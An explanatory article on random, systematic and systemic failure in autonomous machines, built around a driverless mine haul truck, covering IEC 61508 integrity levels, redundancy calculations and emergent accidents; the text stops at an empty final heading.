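# Systematic and systemic failure in autonomous systems, and what each requires of safety assurance

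## Random, systematic and systemic failure: the terms and their origins

Safety engineers classify machine failures by how they arise, because the cause largely determines what can prevent them. People often confuse systematic and systemic failure because the names are so similar. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in a system's specification, design, manufacture, maintenance or modification, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A systemic failure arises at the level of the whole system, from interactions among its parts, operators and surroundings. Both differ from random hardware failure, in which a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. All three matter for autonomous machines, which have no driver on board to compensate for the control system's errors.

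A driverless haul truck descending a ramp in an open-pit mine might hit a parked vehicle because of a random, systematic or systemic failure. A random hardware failure occurs if a valve in the brake circuit has worn until it no longer passes enough pressure. A systematic failure occurs if an engineer calculated the software's downhill speed limit from the mass of an empty truck, so that a loaded truck always needs more road to stop than the software allows for. A systemic failure can occur even when the valve and the limit are both sound. Suppose a water cart has just sprayed the ramp on schedule to keep the dust down. The truck keeps to its permitted speed, its sensors detect the vehicle at their specified range and its brakes apply their specified force, but it slides into the vehicle because nobody had worked out the stopping distance for that combination. Some engineers would dispute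 the label "systemic" here and call the missing calculation a gap in the specification.

### The basic vocabulary

In safety engineering, a fault is a state and a failure is an event. The main reference is IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a fault as an "abnormal condition" that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform a required function. A failure is the end of that capability, or operation "in any way other than as required". The OPC Foundation, an industrial-automation body, reprints these definitions. The second part of the definition of failure matters for software, because the code with the wrong speed limit runs normally but doesn't do what the truck needs.

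The IEC's general vocabulary, published online as Electropedia, puts fault and failure in the opposite order. In it, a failure is an event that results in a fault, as when a pump seizes and afterwards cannot run. But its 2015 entry for *fault* also covers faults that come from a deficiency in an earlier stage of the life cycle, such as specification or design. For software failures, it is more useful to put the fault first, because the defect is in the code from the beginning and the failure comes when particular input data activate it.

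A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. A loaded truck moving on a ramp too fast to stop within the road ahead is in a hazardous state even when the ramp is otherwise empty.

A safety function is a function that engineers intend to "achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. *Safety Function*, an entry in the International Association of Drilling Contractors' IADC Lexicon, reproduces this wording. On the truck, stopping for an obstacle is a safety function, and so is stopping when the truck loses contact with the control centre. Engineers specify both what such a function must do and how dependably it must do it. IEC (2022), in an overview of IEC 61508, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers specify the required dependability as one of four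 safety integrity levels (SILs).

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs", according to Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013). System safety is wider. *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023), from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an association of mining companies, equipment makers and researchers, describes it as covering machines, human factors, the environment and the interfaces between them. The wet ramp shows the difference, because the truck hit the vehicle even though its sensors and brakes responded correctly to their inputs.

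Assurance gives justified confidence that a system is safe, through analysis, testing, audits and monitoring of operations. Much of that work goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The Global Mining Guidelines Group calls for two safety cases for an autonomous mining system. In the first, the supplier argues that the product is safe in generic applications, such as underground mines, and in the second, the operator argues that it is safe at a particular site.

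### The formal definitions

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines two kinds of failure, random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. Nobody can predict when a given brake valve will wear out, but a manufacturer with thousands of valves in service can measure how many wear out in a year and base calculations on that rate.

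IEC 61508-4 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) repeats this wording. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operational procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor can eliminate it. "Deterministic" here means that the failure follows whenever the cause is present and the triggering conditions occur. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the definitions of random and systematic failure "more than a little mystifying".

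IEC 60050, the vocabulary behind Electropedia, defines a systematic failure from the user's side, as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". Deliberately applying those conditions reproduces the failure, although a reproducible failure need not be systematic. If the loaded haul truck overruns on the ramp, it will overrun by about as much after being fitted with new brakes of the same type. According to a note in an older version of the IEC 60050 entry, corrective maintenance without modification will usually not remove the cause.

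A fleet's failure rate is meaningful for valves because they wear out more or less independently on different trucks. It is less meaningful for a wrong limit in shared software, which is present on every truck at once. Koopman and Widen (2024) make this point about self-driving cars in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. One defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone could roll it back, and forecasts that assume random, independent failures would not account for it.

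The wording of IEC 61508-4 dates from the second edition (IEC, 2010), which replaced the first edition of 1998. The draft third edition that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote adds definitions for classes of software technology, including artificial intelligence, and clarifies various others. IEC registered the final text for approval in June 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

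IEC 61508 divides failures into random and systematic, with no separate category for systemic failure. The formal definition of that term comes from ISO/TR 12489, a narrower technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2013) on calculating the reliability of safety systems in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. A systemic failure, or "holistic failure", is a failure at system level which "cannot be simply described from the individual component failures". A note to the definition cites Aristotle's remark that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. The IADC Lexicon reproduces the entry on its *Systemic Failure* page.

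An example in a further note to the entry broadens the term considerably. Components, on this account, have only failure modes, which become dangerous or safe only when the component is built into a safety system. A valve that fails to close is dangerous if it belongs to a system that must close it on demand; otherwise the failure does not matter. Dangerous failures are therefore "typical systemic failures". By that reasoning, even the worn brake valve's failure is systemic, because the danger comes from the valve's place in the braking system, although the wear is random. So the term in ISO/TR 12489 covers more than accidents in which every part works, and a single event can be random in its cause and systemic in its effect.

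The entry ends with a warning not to confuse "systematic" and "systemic" failures. The distinction matters in that document because ISO limited the report to calculations about random failures and excluded systematic ones, while acknowledging that field data include some systematic failures. A reader who confused the two words would conclude that the report also excluded system-level failures, when much of it is about calculating how component failures combine.

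### Where the two words come from

*Systematic* is a term from functional safety engineering, where its opposite is *random*. People who take measurements distinguish systematic from random error in the same way. A badly calibrated scale is wrong by the same amount every time, whereas random error varies between readings. According to the IEC's overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. During the 1980s, computers took over more and more safety functions from hard-wired circuits, and random hardware failures turned out not to be the main problem.

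Ron Bell, an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, listed the findings from those early installations in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational health and safety. People had introduced computer control with poor planning, inadequate safety requirements and inadequate procedures for validating software. Their documents described what they thought was in the plant, which was sometimes different from what was there. None of these problems came from wear, and testing alone could not settle whether such a system was safe, because even a simple safety function now ran on electronics far more complex than the wiring it replaced. British and German bodies wrote guidance, and the IEC began work on a general standard, first numbered 1508, which became IEC 61508. The IEC's overview gives the importance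 of systematic failures as the reason for having safety integrity levels.

The term *systemic* comes from system safety and contrasts the whole with its parts. The Global Mining Guidelines Group traces the need for system safety to the mid-twentieth century, when systems in nuclear power, civil aviation, defence and space grew larger and more complex. Engineers could not always rely on testing and learning from experience, and the risk of unexpected failures rose where they gave too little thought to the interactions between subsystems. The group explains the approach with nearly the same remark that ISO borrowed from Aristotle, that a system is more than the sum of its parts.

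In complex-systems theory, an emergent property is a property of the whole that appears only when parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. A traffic jam is an example, since it is not a property of any single car. Engineers can treat safety as emergent too, because nobody can tell whether a brake is safe without knowing the truck, the load and the road. Researchers at the University of York have built a framework for analysing systemic failure on this idea.

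### How practice mixes them

The mining guideline, written for operators of driverless haul trucks, has a section headed "Management of systematic failures". It attributes these failures to problems in "a process, system, organization or product" that indicate fundamental or structural issues. This description differs from the IEC's, which is based on a deterministic cause. The section then advises mine operators to have a protocol for detecting "possible systemic failures" before an incident, for example by simulation, and to consider systemic failures in their response plans.

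Most of the remaining advice fits the IEC's sense. Operators should give the supplier enough data to re-enact the failure in a controlled environment, which suits a defect that produces the same failure each time. They should also have a rollback procedure, which suits a defect introduced by an upgrade. Neither would help much with the wet ramp, because testing the truck alone on a rig would show nothing wrong and there may be no earlier version of the software without the problem.

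The guideline's glossary defines "systematic" as done according to a system or method, and "systemic" as referring to an impact on an entire system. It illustrates both with the same case, a mine with no process for managing change. The shared example makes some sense, because without such a process a faulty upgrade can reach the trucks, and so can an upgrade that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with something else on site. However, the glossary would not help an operator tell which of these had happened.

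The drilling lexicon's page headed "Systemic Failure" gives two definitions, both from ISO/TR 12489. One is for systemic failure. The other is for *systematic* failure and is under the wrong heading, even though its last note is a warning not to confuse the two terms.

### What depends on the distinction

An engineer who puts a failure in the wrong category is likely to pick the wrong analysis and the wrong remedy. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) suits the worn valve because it examines how each part can fail and what follows. The remedy is a better valve, a spare one in parallel, or earlier replacement. None of that addresses the wrong speed limit, which requires someone to check the specification against what a loaded truck really does and the supplier to correct the software on every truck that runs it. On the wet ramp all the components would pass, so the analysis has to start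 from interactions, as in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how control over the system can become unsafe with or without a broken part. The remedy may lie outside the truck, in the watering schedule or in a rule that closes a ramp until it dries. Certification is limited in a similar way. IEC 62061, the standard for the safety-related control systems of machines, sets requirements for avoiding systematic hardware failures and controlling systematic faults, but covers only risks that arise directly from the hazards of a machine or of a group of machines working in coordination (IEC, 2026). A certificate on that basis supports a claim about the truck's control system but provides little evidence about the state of the road or where people park. The Global Mining Guidelines Group accordingly tells mines to analyse a system locally even when the supplier has followed a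 structured safety process and delivered a safe and reliable product.

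## How systematic failures arise and how integrity levels address them

The haul truck's wrong speed limit shows how a systematic failure develops. Suppose the engineer sets the limit so that the truck can stop within 40 metres on a downhill ramp, using the truck's empty mass, the only mass listed on the data sheet. The arithmetic is correct. The limit goes into the specification, and a programmer writes code that applies it exactly.

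Other people then check the work without finding the mistake. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how engineers usually verify each phase of software development by comparing its output with its input. A reviewer who compares the code with the specification finds that they agree, because both contain the wrong number. Tests derived from the specification pass for the same reason. Validation, which checks how well the finished system does its job, could expose the wrong limit, but only if somebody tries a loaded truck on a steep ramp. If the commissioning team uses empty trucks, the fault goes into service.

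It has no effect there until the triggering conditions occur. An empty truck stops within 40 metres, and so does a loaded truck on level ground. A loaded truck on the ramp needs 60 metres, which is harmless while the road ahead is clear. The mine may run for months before a vehicle pulls out 50 metres in front of a loaded truck on the ramp. Bell's list of triggers includes particular combinations of inputs, such as this one, as well as environmental conditions, wrong or incomplete sensor data, and operators' data-entry mistakes. Any other truck in the fleet would have failed the same way.

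IEC 61508 divides a safety system's life into 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning, and mistakes can enter at any of them. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, illustrates the early phases with a car. Engineers first list the ways the car can become dangerous, such as a wheel coming off at high speed. They turn each danger into a constraint, such as that the wheels must be attached firmly enough not to come loose, and then allocate it to the relevant parts, such as hubs and axles. Later phases include deciding how often a mechanic checks the wheel nuts. If nobody lists a danger at the start, it leads to no constraint, design feature or maintenance check, and the later paperwork still looks complete.

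Hardware has systematic faults too. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a designer who fits a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needs a 5-volt one. A sound design can also become faulty when something around it changes. Lundteigen notes that replacing a sensor with one with a different measurement range may require engineers to revise the original hazard analysis. On the truck, a correct speed limit would become wrong if the mine fitted larger trays and nobody recalculated the loaded mass.

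### Which phases the mistakes come from

The best-known evidence on how systematic failures arise is *Out of control* (2003), a booklet first published in 1995 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, 22 of them in summary form, and assigned a primary cause to each. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a news report on the second edition, gives the share of incidents for each cause. Multiplying each share by 34 and rounding gives the number of incidents.

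| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control system failures are present before operation begins. That matches the combined share for specification and design, 59%. Adding installation and commissioning, which also come before operation, raises the share to 65%.

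The sample is too small for most comparisons between phases. If the 34 incidents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share due to specification would run from about 29% to 61%, and for design from about 6% to 30%. Specification probably does lead design, but we can infer very little from the order of the smaller categories. The sample was also not random. HSE says the booklet is meant to raise awareness through case studies showing that obvious defects could have been prevented, and incidents with a clear lesson suit that purpose better than obscure ones.

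Assigning a single primary cause also takes judgement. With hindsight, an investigator can describe almost any accident, including the one on the wet ramp, as something the specification should have covered. Doing so would inflate the largest category. Because HSE traced every incident to a lifecycle phase, the figures also cannot show how common systematic failures are compared with failures from ordinary wear.

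HSE left the analysis unchanged in the 2003 edition and considers the findings still valid despite substantial advances in control technology. Engineers evidently agree, since IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) describes the booklet as still one of the most cited publications on functional safety. But the incidents all predate commercial driverless haul trucks, and HSE has no newer sample to support its judgement. The study is good evidence that mistakes in specifications cause serious incidents, but weak evidence for any particular percentage today.

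### The two-part answer in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for random hardware failures and addresses systematic failures with requirements on how people develop the system. Both the target and the requirements depend on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the safety function, which engineers choose by comparing the risk without the function to the risk they can accept.

The form of the numerical target depends on how often the machine needs the function. If that is less than once a year on average, the target is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function doesn't work when needed. For functions used more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the bands as follows, each including its lower limit but not its upper one.

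| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Equivalent to failing once in | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

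A function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 5 × 10⁻³ fails on average once in 200 demands. If the demand comes once a year, the function reduces the dangerous event to once in 200 years. A driverless truck stops for obstacles far more than once a year, so the hourly failure rate applies to that function instead. The PFD applies to functions such as a backup that sets the parking brake when the main brake circuit loses pressure. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that dependable, although railway signalling relies on it.

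Even for hardware, IEC 61508 requires more than a low calculated failure rate. It also sets a minimum level of redundancy, based on the device's complexity and the fraction of its failures that are safe or caught by its own diagnostics. For a complex device with a fraction between 60% and 90%, one unit supports SIL 1 at most, and SIL 2 requires a second.

The counterpart for systematic failures is systematic capability. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a talk by a British consultancy, reproduces the definition in IEC 61508-4: a measure of confidence that an element's protection against systematic failure meets the requirements, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. The SIL applies to a whole function, such as setting the parking brake, while systematic capability applies to an element used in it, such as a controller. People have confused the two often enough that the IEC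 clarifies the difference in the third edition of the standard, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue page that lists voting on the draft as closed on 13 November 2026.

*Back to Basics 14 Systematic Capability*, from the safety equipment certifier exida, says a supplier earns a systematic capability rating through fault avoidance and fault control. Fault avoidance means using development procedures intended to prevent design errors. Fault control means building mechanisms into the product that limit the effect of the remaining errors, such as a diagnostic that detects when software is not executing correctly. Such a diagnostic would not detect the problem with the truck's speed limit, because the software executes correctly.

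The required effort rises with the SIL. In a table that Lundteigen adapts from IEC 61508-2, project management and step-by-step documentation are mandatory at every SIL, but the required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Field experience can also count as evidence. According to *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026), IEC 61508-2 requires 10,000 hours of operation and one year of experience for the low grade, and 10 million hours and two years for the high grade. Both grades require at least ten devices in different applications.

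Lundteigen explains that engineers use a SIL as well as a probability because the probability gives them no guidance on software, procedures or tools and does not account for all types of failure. The process requirements are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL. The probability calculation therefore relies on the assumption that the development process has worked.

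### What redundancy achieves

Duplicating a part is the standard defence against random failure. Its benefit can be calculated for the truck's backup brake function, where one channel consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve. Suppose dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss occur in a channel at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years, and mechanics test the channel every year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours.

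This kind of failure stays hidden until the next test. The probability that the channel has failed by time t is about λt, which grows from zero just after one test to λτ, or 0.00876, just before the next. Its average over the year is λτ/2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band.

If a second, identical channel can set the brake without the first, the function is lost only when both channels have failed. The probability of this at time t is about (λt)², and its average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band. Squaring the single-channel average would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be out of action at the same time, late in the year. Lundteigen and Rausand derive these formulas in their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. They assume that the channels are identical, independent and tested at the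 same time, that the failure rate is constant, and that repairs and failures caught by diagnostics do not contribute significantly.

Independence is the assumption that usually fails. Both valves may come from the same bad batch, or one mechanic may adjust both sensors wrongly. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a common cause and disables both channels. If β is 10%, the independent part of the failure probability falls slightly, to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the common-cause part adds βλτ/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 95% of it from common causes, so the function drops from SIL 4 to SIL 3. A third identical channel would only reduce the total to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

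The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the fuller formula in IEC 61508-6, which has the same structure with extra terms for repair time and for failures that diagnostics detect. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two channels with the same rate and test interval as here, and a repair that takes a month. If the whole function is out of service during the repair while the equipment keeps running, this outage adds 1.5 × 10⁻³ to the probability, more than fifty times the contribution from hidden failures in two independent channels.

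A shared software fault has a much larger effect than any of these. Suppose both controllers run the same program, and the program misreads the pressure signal whenever the pressure falls faster than a certain rate. Both channels then fail together.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Band for that figure |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Two independent channels | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
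| Two channels, 10% common cause | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Two channels with the same software fault, once its trigger occurs | 1 | None |

The overall probability of failure on demand depends on how often the trigger occurs. If one pressure loss in a hundred is fast enough to cause the failure, that probability is at least 10⁻², and a design that looked like SIL 3 performs at SIL 1. Adding identical channels does not change this. Testing twice as often would halve the single-channel figure for hardware, but it does not help here, because a mechanic who lowers the pressure gently at each test will find both channels working every time. Adjusting β does not correct the calculation either, because β is a share of the hardware failure rate, and the frequency of fast pressure losses is unrelated to how quickly valves wear out. The third edition of IEC 61508-2 introduces requirements on common-cause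 failures, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

### The dispute over "random" failures

Leaving systematic failures out of the calculation requires someone to sort real failures into random and systematic, and engineers disagree about how to do that. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* explains that the standards committees excluded systematic failures from future failure rates because they assumed a change to a design or procedure would remove such failures permanently. exida objects that fixes do not always work, and that people apply the definitions very differently, with some sites classifying most failures as systematic.

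Suppose a mine's brake valves have 24 dangerous hidden failures in 10 million hours of service. With yearly tests, a single valve has a PFD of about 1.05 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 band. If an analyst attributes 18 of the failures to poor installation, calls them systematic and leaves them out, the calculated PFD falls to 2.6 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band, although the valves have not changed. If the installers carry on as before, the truck's protection is worse than documented. In the exida webinar *All Systematic Failures are Random*, Stewart (2016) presented a survey in which respondents classified real failures, and argued that leaving out the many they called systematic would give unrealistically low failure rates and possibly dangerous designs.

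exida's remedy is to count every failure and also review each one to see whether anyone can prevent it. If a fix works, later data will show fewer failures. This is a sensible rule for a part that fails now and then across a large population. exida also certifies equipment, and its argument favours the kind of failure database such companies work with, but the point about unproven fixes stands on its own.

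The Analog Devices post questions whether any failure is truly random. If a part wears out during its service life, somebody chose a part unsuited to the job. If it fails in its first weeks, the factory should have screened it out. Inspection often shows that even a mid-life failure happened where a metal track on the chip could have been wider. The post's hardest case is a depth camera whose distance readings vary by 10 millimetres (one standard deviation). A designer allows a margin of five standard deviations and can calculate how often noise will still exceed it, which makes the failure look random. But a camera with half the noise would practically have eliminated the problem, so the failure also follows from a design choice.

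On this view, calling a failure *random* may just mean that engineers cannot reproduce it, or that preventing it would cost too much. The post's author also questions exida's advice to treat field failures as random until proven otherwise, because a systematic fault puts every unit of the product at risk and so deserves more alarm. Goble, another exida engineer, wrote in the magazine column *All failures are systematic* that this debate had already gone on for many years.

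Goble's column and Stewart's webinar can both be right despite their seemingly contradictory titles, because every failure may have a cause that somebody could have removed and still occur at a time nobody could have predicted. The practical conflict is over two uses of failure data. exida is right that an installation error counts as much as corrosion when estimating how often a truck's valve will fail next year. But when deciding what to do the day after a failure, engineers should first investigate a possible shared defect, as the Analog Devices engineer argues, because waiting for a trend could mean waiting for a second truck to fail. Neither approach helps with a fault whose trigger has never occurred, since it has caused no failures to classify.

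### Whether software failure can have a probability

Software can have a meaningful failure probability when its inputs are random, although engineers often conclude otherwise because software does not wear out. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of two decades of research, describes a widespread view that software behaves randomly only if its inputs are random or the electronics beneath it develop a fault. The inputs to a machine in the open are random in this sense, since nobody knows when the next vehicle will pull out. In 1991, the software researcher Bev Littlewood built on this idea with statistical models that predict how likely development defects are to appear during use.

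In the example of the truck's speed limit, the load, the slope and the distance to the obstacle determine whether the software fails. The probability of failure depends on how often those conditions coincide. Suppose one obstacle stop in ten involves a loaded truck going downhill, and in one of every twenty of those the obstacle appears between 40 and 60 metres ahead. The software then fails in one stop out of 200, and this probability can go into the same calculation as the valve failures.

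However, that probability applies to only one mine. At a mountain mine that hauls ore downhill, half of all obstacle stops might involve a loaded truck on a descent, and the same software would then fail in one stop out of 40. A supplier can quote a valve's wear rate for a range of temperatures and pressures, but a failure probability for software is valid only with a description of the traffic, roads and loads in which it was measured. I think this dependence on operating conditions is the strongest reason for caution about software probabilities, stronger than the objection that code is deterministic.

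Measuring the figure also takes a lot of testing. If a system meets n independent demands without failing, one can say with 95% confidence that its probability of failure is below about 3/n. Showing that a function is in the SIL 2 band or better takes about 300 failure-free demands, SIL 3 takes 3,000, and SIL 4 takes 30,000, and the mix of demands must be realistic. For functions in continuous use, the same rule applies to hours. The 10 million hours that count as high-grade field experience would support a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2, if they were free of dangerous failures. Support for SIL 3 takes 30 million hours. Lundteigen reports that exida suggests the same amount for hardware failure rates, and calculates that a thousand devices would need 3.4 years to accumulate it. She adds that a hardware or software upgrade can make the data invalid, so a supplier that updates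 its trucks every few months might never accumulate enough.

Two different programs in the two channels would be less likely to share a fault, and Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to calculate the probability of failure for one form of such a design. But two teams working from one specification would both repeat its mistakes, including the empty truck's mass. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, the IEC has revised the annex on evidence from past use in the third edition of the standard, adding new explanations and examples.

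### Whether stricter methods produce fewer dangerous faults

Testing software to these levels is often impractical, so the case for a high-SIL system depends largely on its development process. This assumes that a team using SC 3 methods will leave fewer dangerous faults than a team using SC 2 methods, and that the difference is large enough to meet a target ten times stricter. Very little evidence supports the second assumption.

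The requirements do not rise in proportion to the targets. In the table of design measures that Lundteigen adapts, the five core measures have the same grading at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the only change is that several optional measures, such as simulation and checklists, go from no recommendation to recommended. In her table on programming languages and tools, four of the five measures are highly recommended at every level, and only one, checking error-prone parts of the language, starts at SIL 3. The tables grade effectiveness as low, medium or high and give no figure for the faults that any measure removes. Experts on the standards committees may well have ranked the methods correctly, but the tables do not show that the ranks are a factor of ten apart.

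Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how design and argument patterns, meaning reusable solutions such as redundancy and monitoring, improve claims about a system's safety. Many of these patterns appear in IEC 61508. Their survey does not cover every technique in the standard, and a lack of studies does not show that the methods fail. The incidents HSE studied show that mistakes in specification and design matter. HSE argues that simple precautions would have prevented the incidents, but its study has no comparison group of projects that took those precautions.

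A proper test would be hard to run because researchers would need similar products developed to different integrity levels, and records of every dangerous failure in service. A function used less than once a year would take more than 3,000 device-years to produce the 3,000 demands mentioned above. The comparison would also favour high-SIL products, which tend to be simpler and to come from more experienced teams, so fewer faults in them would not show that the extra procedures were responsible.

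A systematic capability rating is best read as a degree of confidence, in line with its definition. It shows that people looked for mistakes with a certain thoroughness, and a mine has good reason to worry about a supplier who cannot show even that. The rating does not justify adding a software figure to the hardware calculation, or leaving one out as if it were zero. The specification itself also needs thorough checking. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that code matches its specification, are among the most rigorous options in Lundteigen's table. Applied to the haul truck's code, they would have proved that it correctly enforced the specified speed limit, even though that limit was wrong.

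## How systemic failures arise when every part works as specified

A speed limit calculated from the right mass and enforced by proven code would not have prevented the accident on the wet road. To see why, consider an invented example in which the driverless truck travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, along a level haul road. Its sensors detect a parked vehicle at their specified range of 45 metres. The truck covers 11.1 metres in the one second its control system takes to react. The braking distance after that is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. On a dry road the truck slows at 3 m/s², so it brakes in 20.6 metres and stops about 32 metres from where it detected the vehicle, with 13 metres to spare.

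Then a water cart sprays the road to keep the dust down, and the truck can slow at only 1.5 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 41.2 metres, so the truck needs about 52 metres to stop and hits the vehicle at about 17 km/h.

A systemic failure can occur even when every part meets its specification, as on the wet ramp, where the tyres could not transmit the brakes' full force to the surface. A speed limit of 36 km/h would have prevented it, since the truck would then have stopped in about 43 metres. Either a sensor range of 55 metres or lighter watering that let the truck slow at 1.9 m/s² would have done the same. But the truck's supplier, the sensor's manufacturer and the mine's road crew would have had to know about each other's work to see that anything needed changing.

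### Emergence, feedback and tight coupling

Whether a truck can stop in time is an emergent property, because it depends on the truck's speed, sensors and tyres and on the state of the road. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this idea in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) to distinguish safety from reliability. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but not its safety. An accident also doesn't prove that a part failed. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

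Leveson calls accidents in which every part works as specified component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents. NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an example. The likely explanation is that the sensors on the landing legs produced a false signal of ground contact when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software then shut down the descent engines, as its requirements demanded, and the spacecraft fell. The requirements did not mention the sensor noise or specify that the software should ignore the sensors until the spacecraft was within 40 metres of the surface.

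Interactions are harder to follow when they involve feedback, in which a machine's actions change the conditions it then responds to. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes how a driverless car affects the people around it, whose reactions the car must then interpret. In a mine, dispatch software might send empty trucks to whichever of two loaders has the shorter queue, using truck positions that are several minutes old. By the time the trucks arrive, that queue is the longer one, so the software sends the next group to the other loader. The longer queue keeps switching between loaders, although every instruction made sense given the data available.

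A 2020 report for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg), lists this kind of oscillation among several patterns of emergent misbehaviour. Another is unwanted synchronisation, in which normally independent systems begin to act together, as when every truck in a fleet stops at once because the radio network has dropped out. In a deadlock, each of two trucks at a junction waits for the other to go. The report also covers a 2019 disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations, where every component behaved as designed but backup systems did not start because the power supply had not failed badly enough to trigger them.

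Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack in between. A stockpile of ore between the pit and the crusher loosens the coupling, because the crusher can keep working for a while if the trucks stop. There is no such buffer between the truck and the parked vehicle. At 40 km/h the truck covers the 45 metres in four seconds, too little time for someone in the control room to notice the problem and intervene.

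The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how tight coupling can lead to an accident even when the protective devices all work as designed. Leveson (2026) describes the sequence in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit, so an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

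### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when several minor faults combined and the operators could not tell what was happening. Perrow classified systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone understands them.

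Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an accident was always one of the system's possible behaviours, and that the designers would probably have removed it if they had foreseen it. On this view, extra safety devices can make matters worse, since each one adds new connections. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power because he thought its potential for catastrophe outweighed its benefits. For a mine, the theory suggests more modest steps, such as longer gaps between trucks or separate roads for vehicles with people in them.

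Perrow's theory is hard to test. He placed industries on his two scales largely by judgement, and a long record without accidents does not refute the theory, because an accident may still happen. A mine manager also cannot use it to estimate how often trucks will collide. The typical accident Perrow describes begins with several small failures, whereas nothing had failed on the wet road.

### Safety as a control problem

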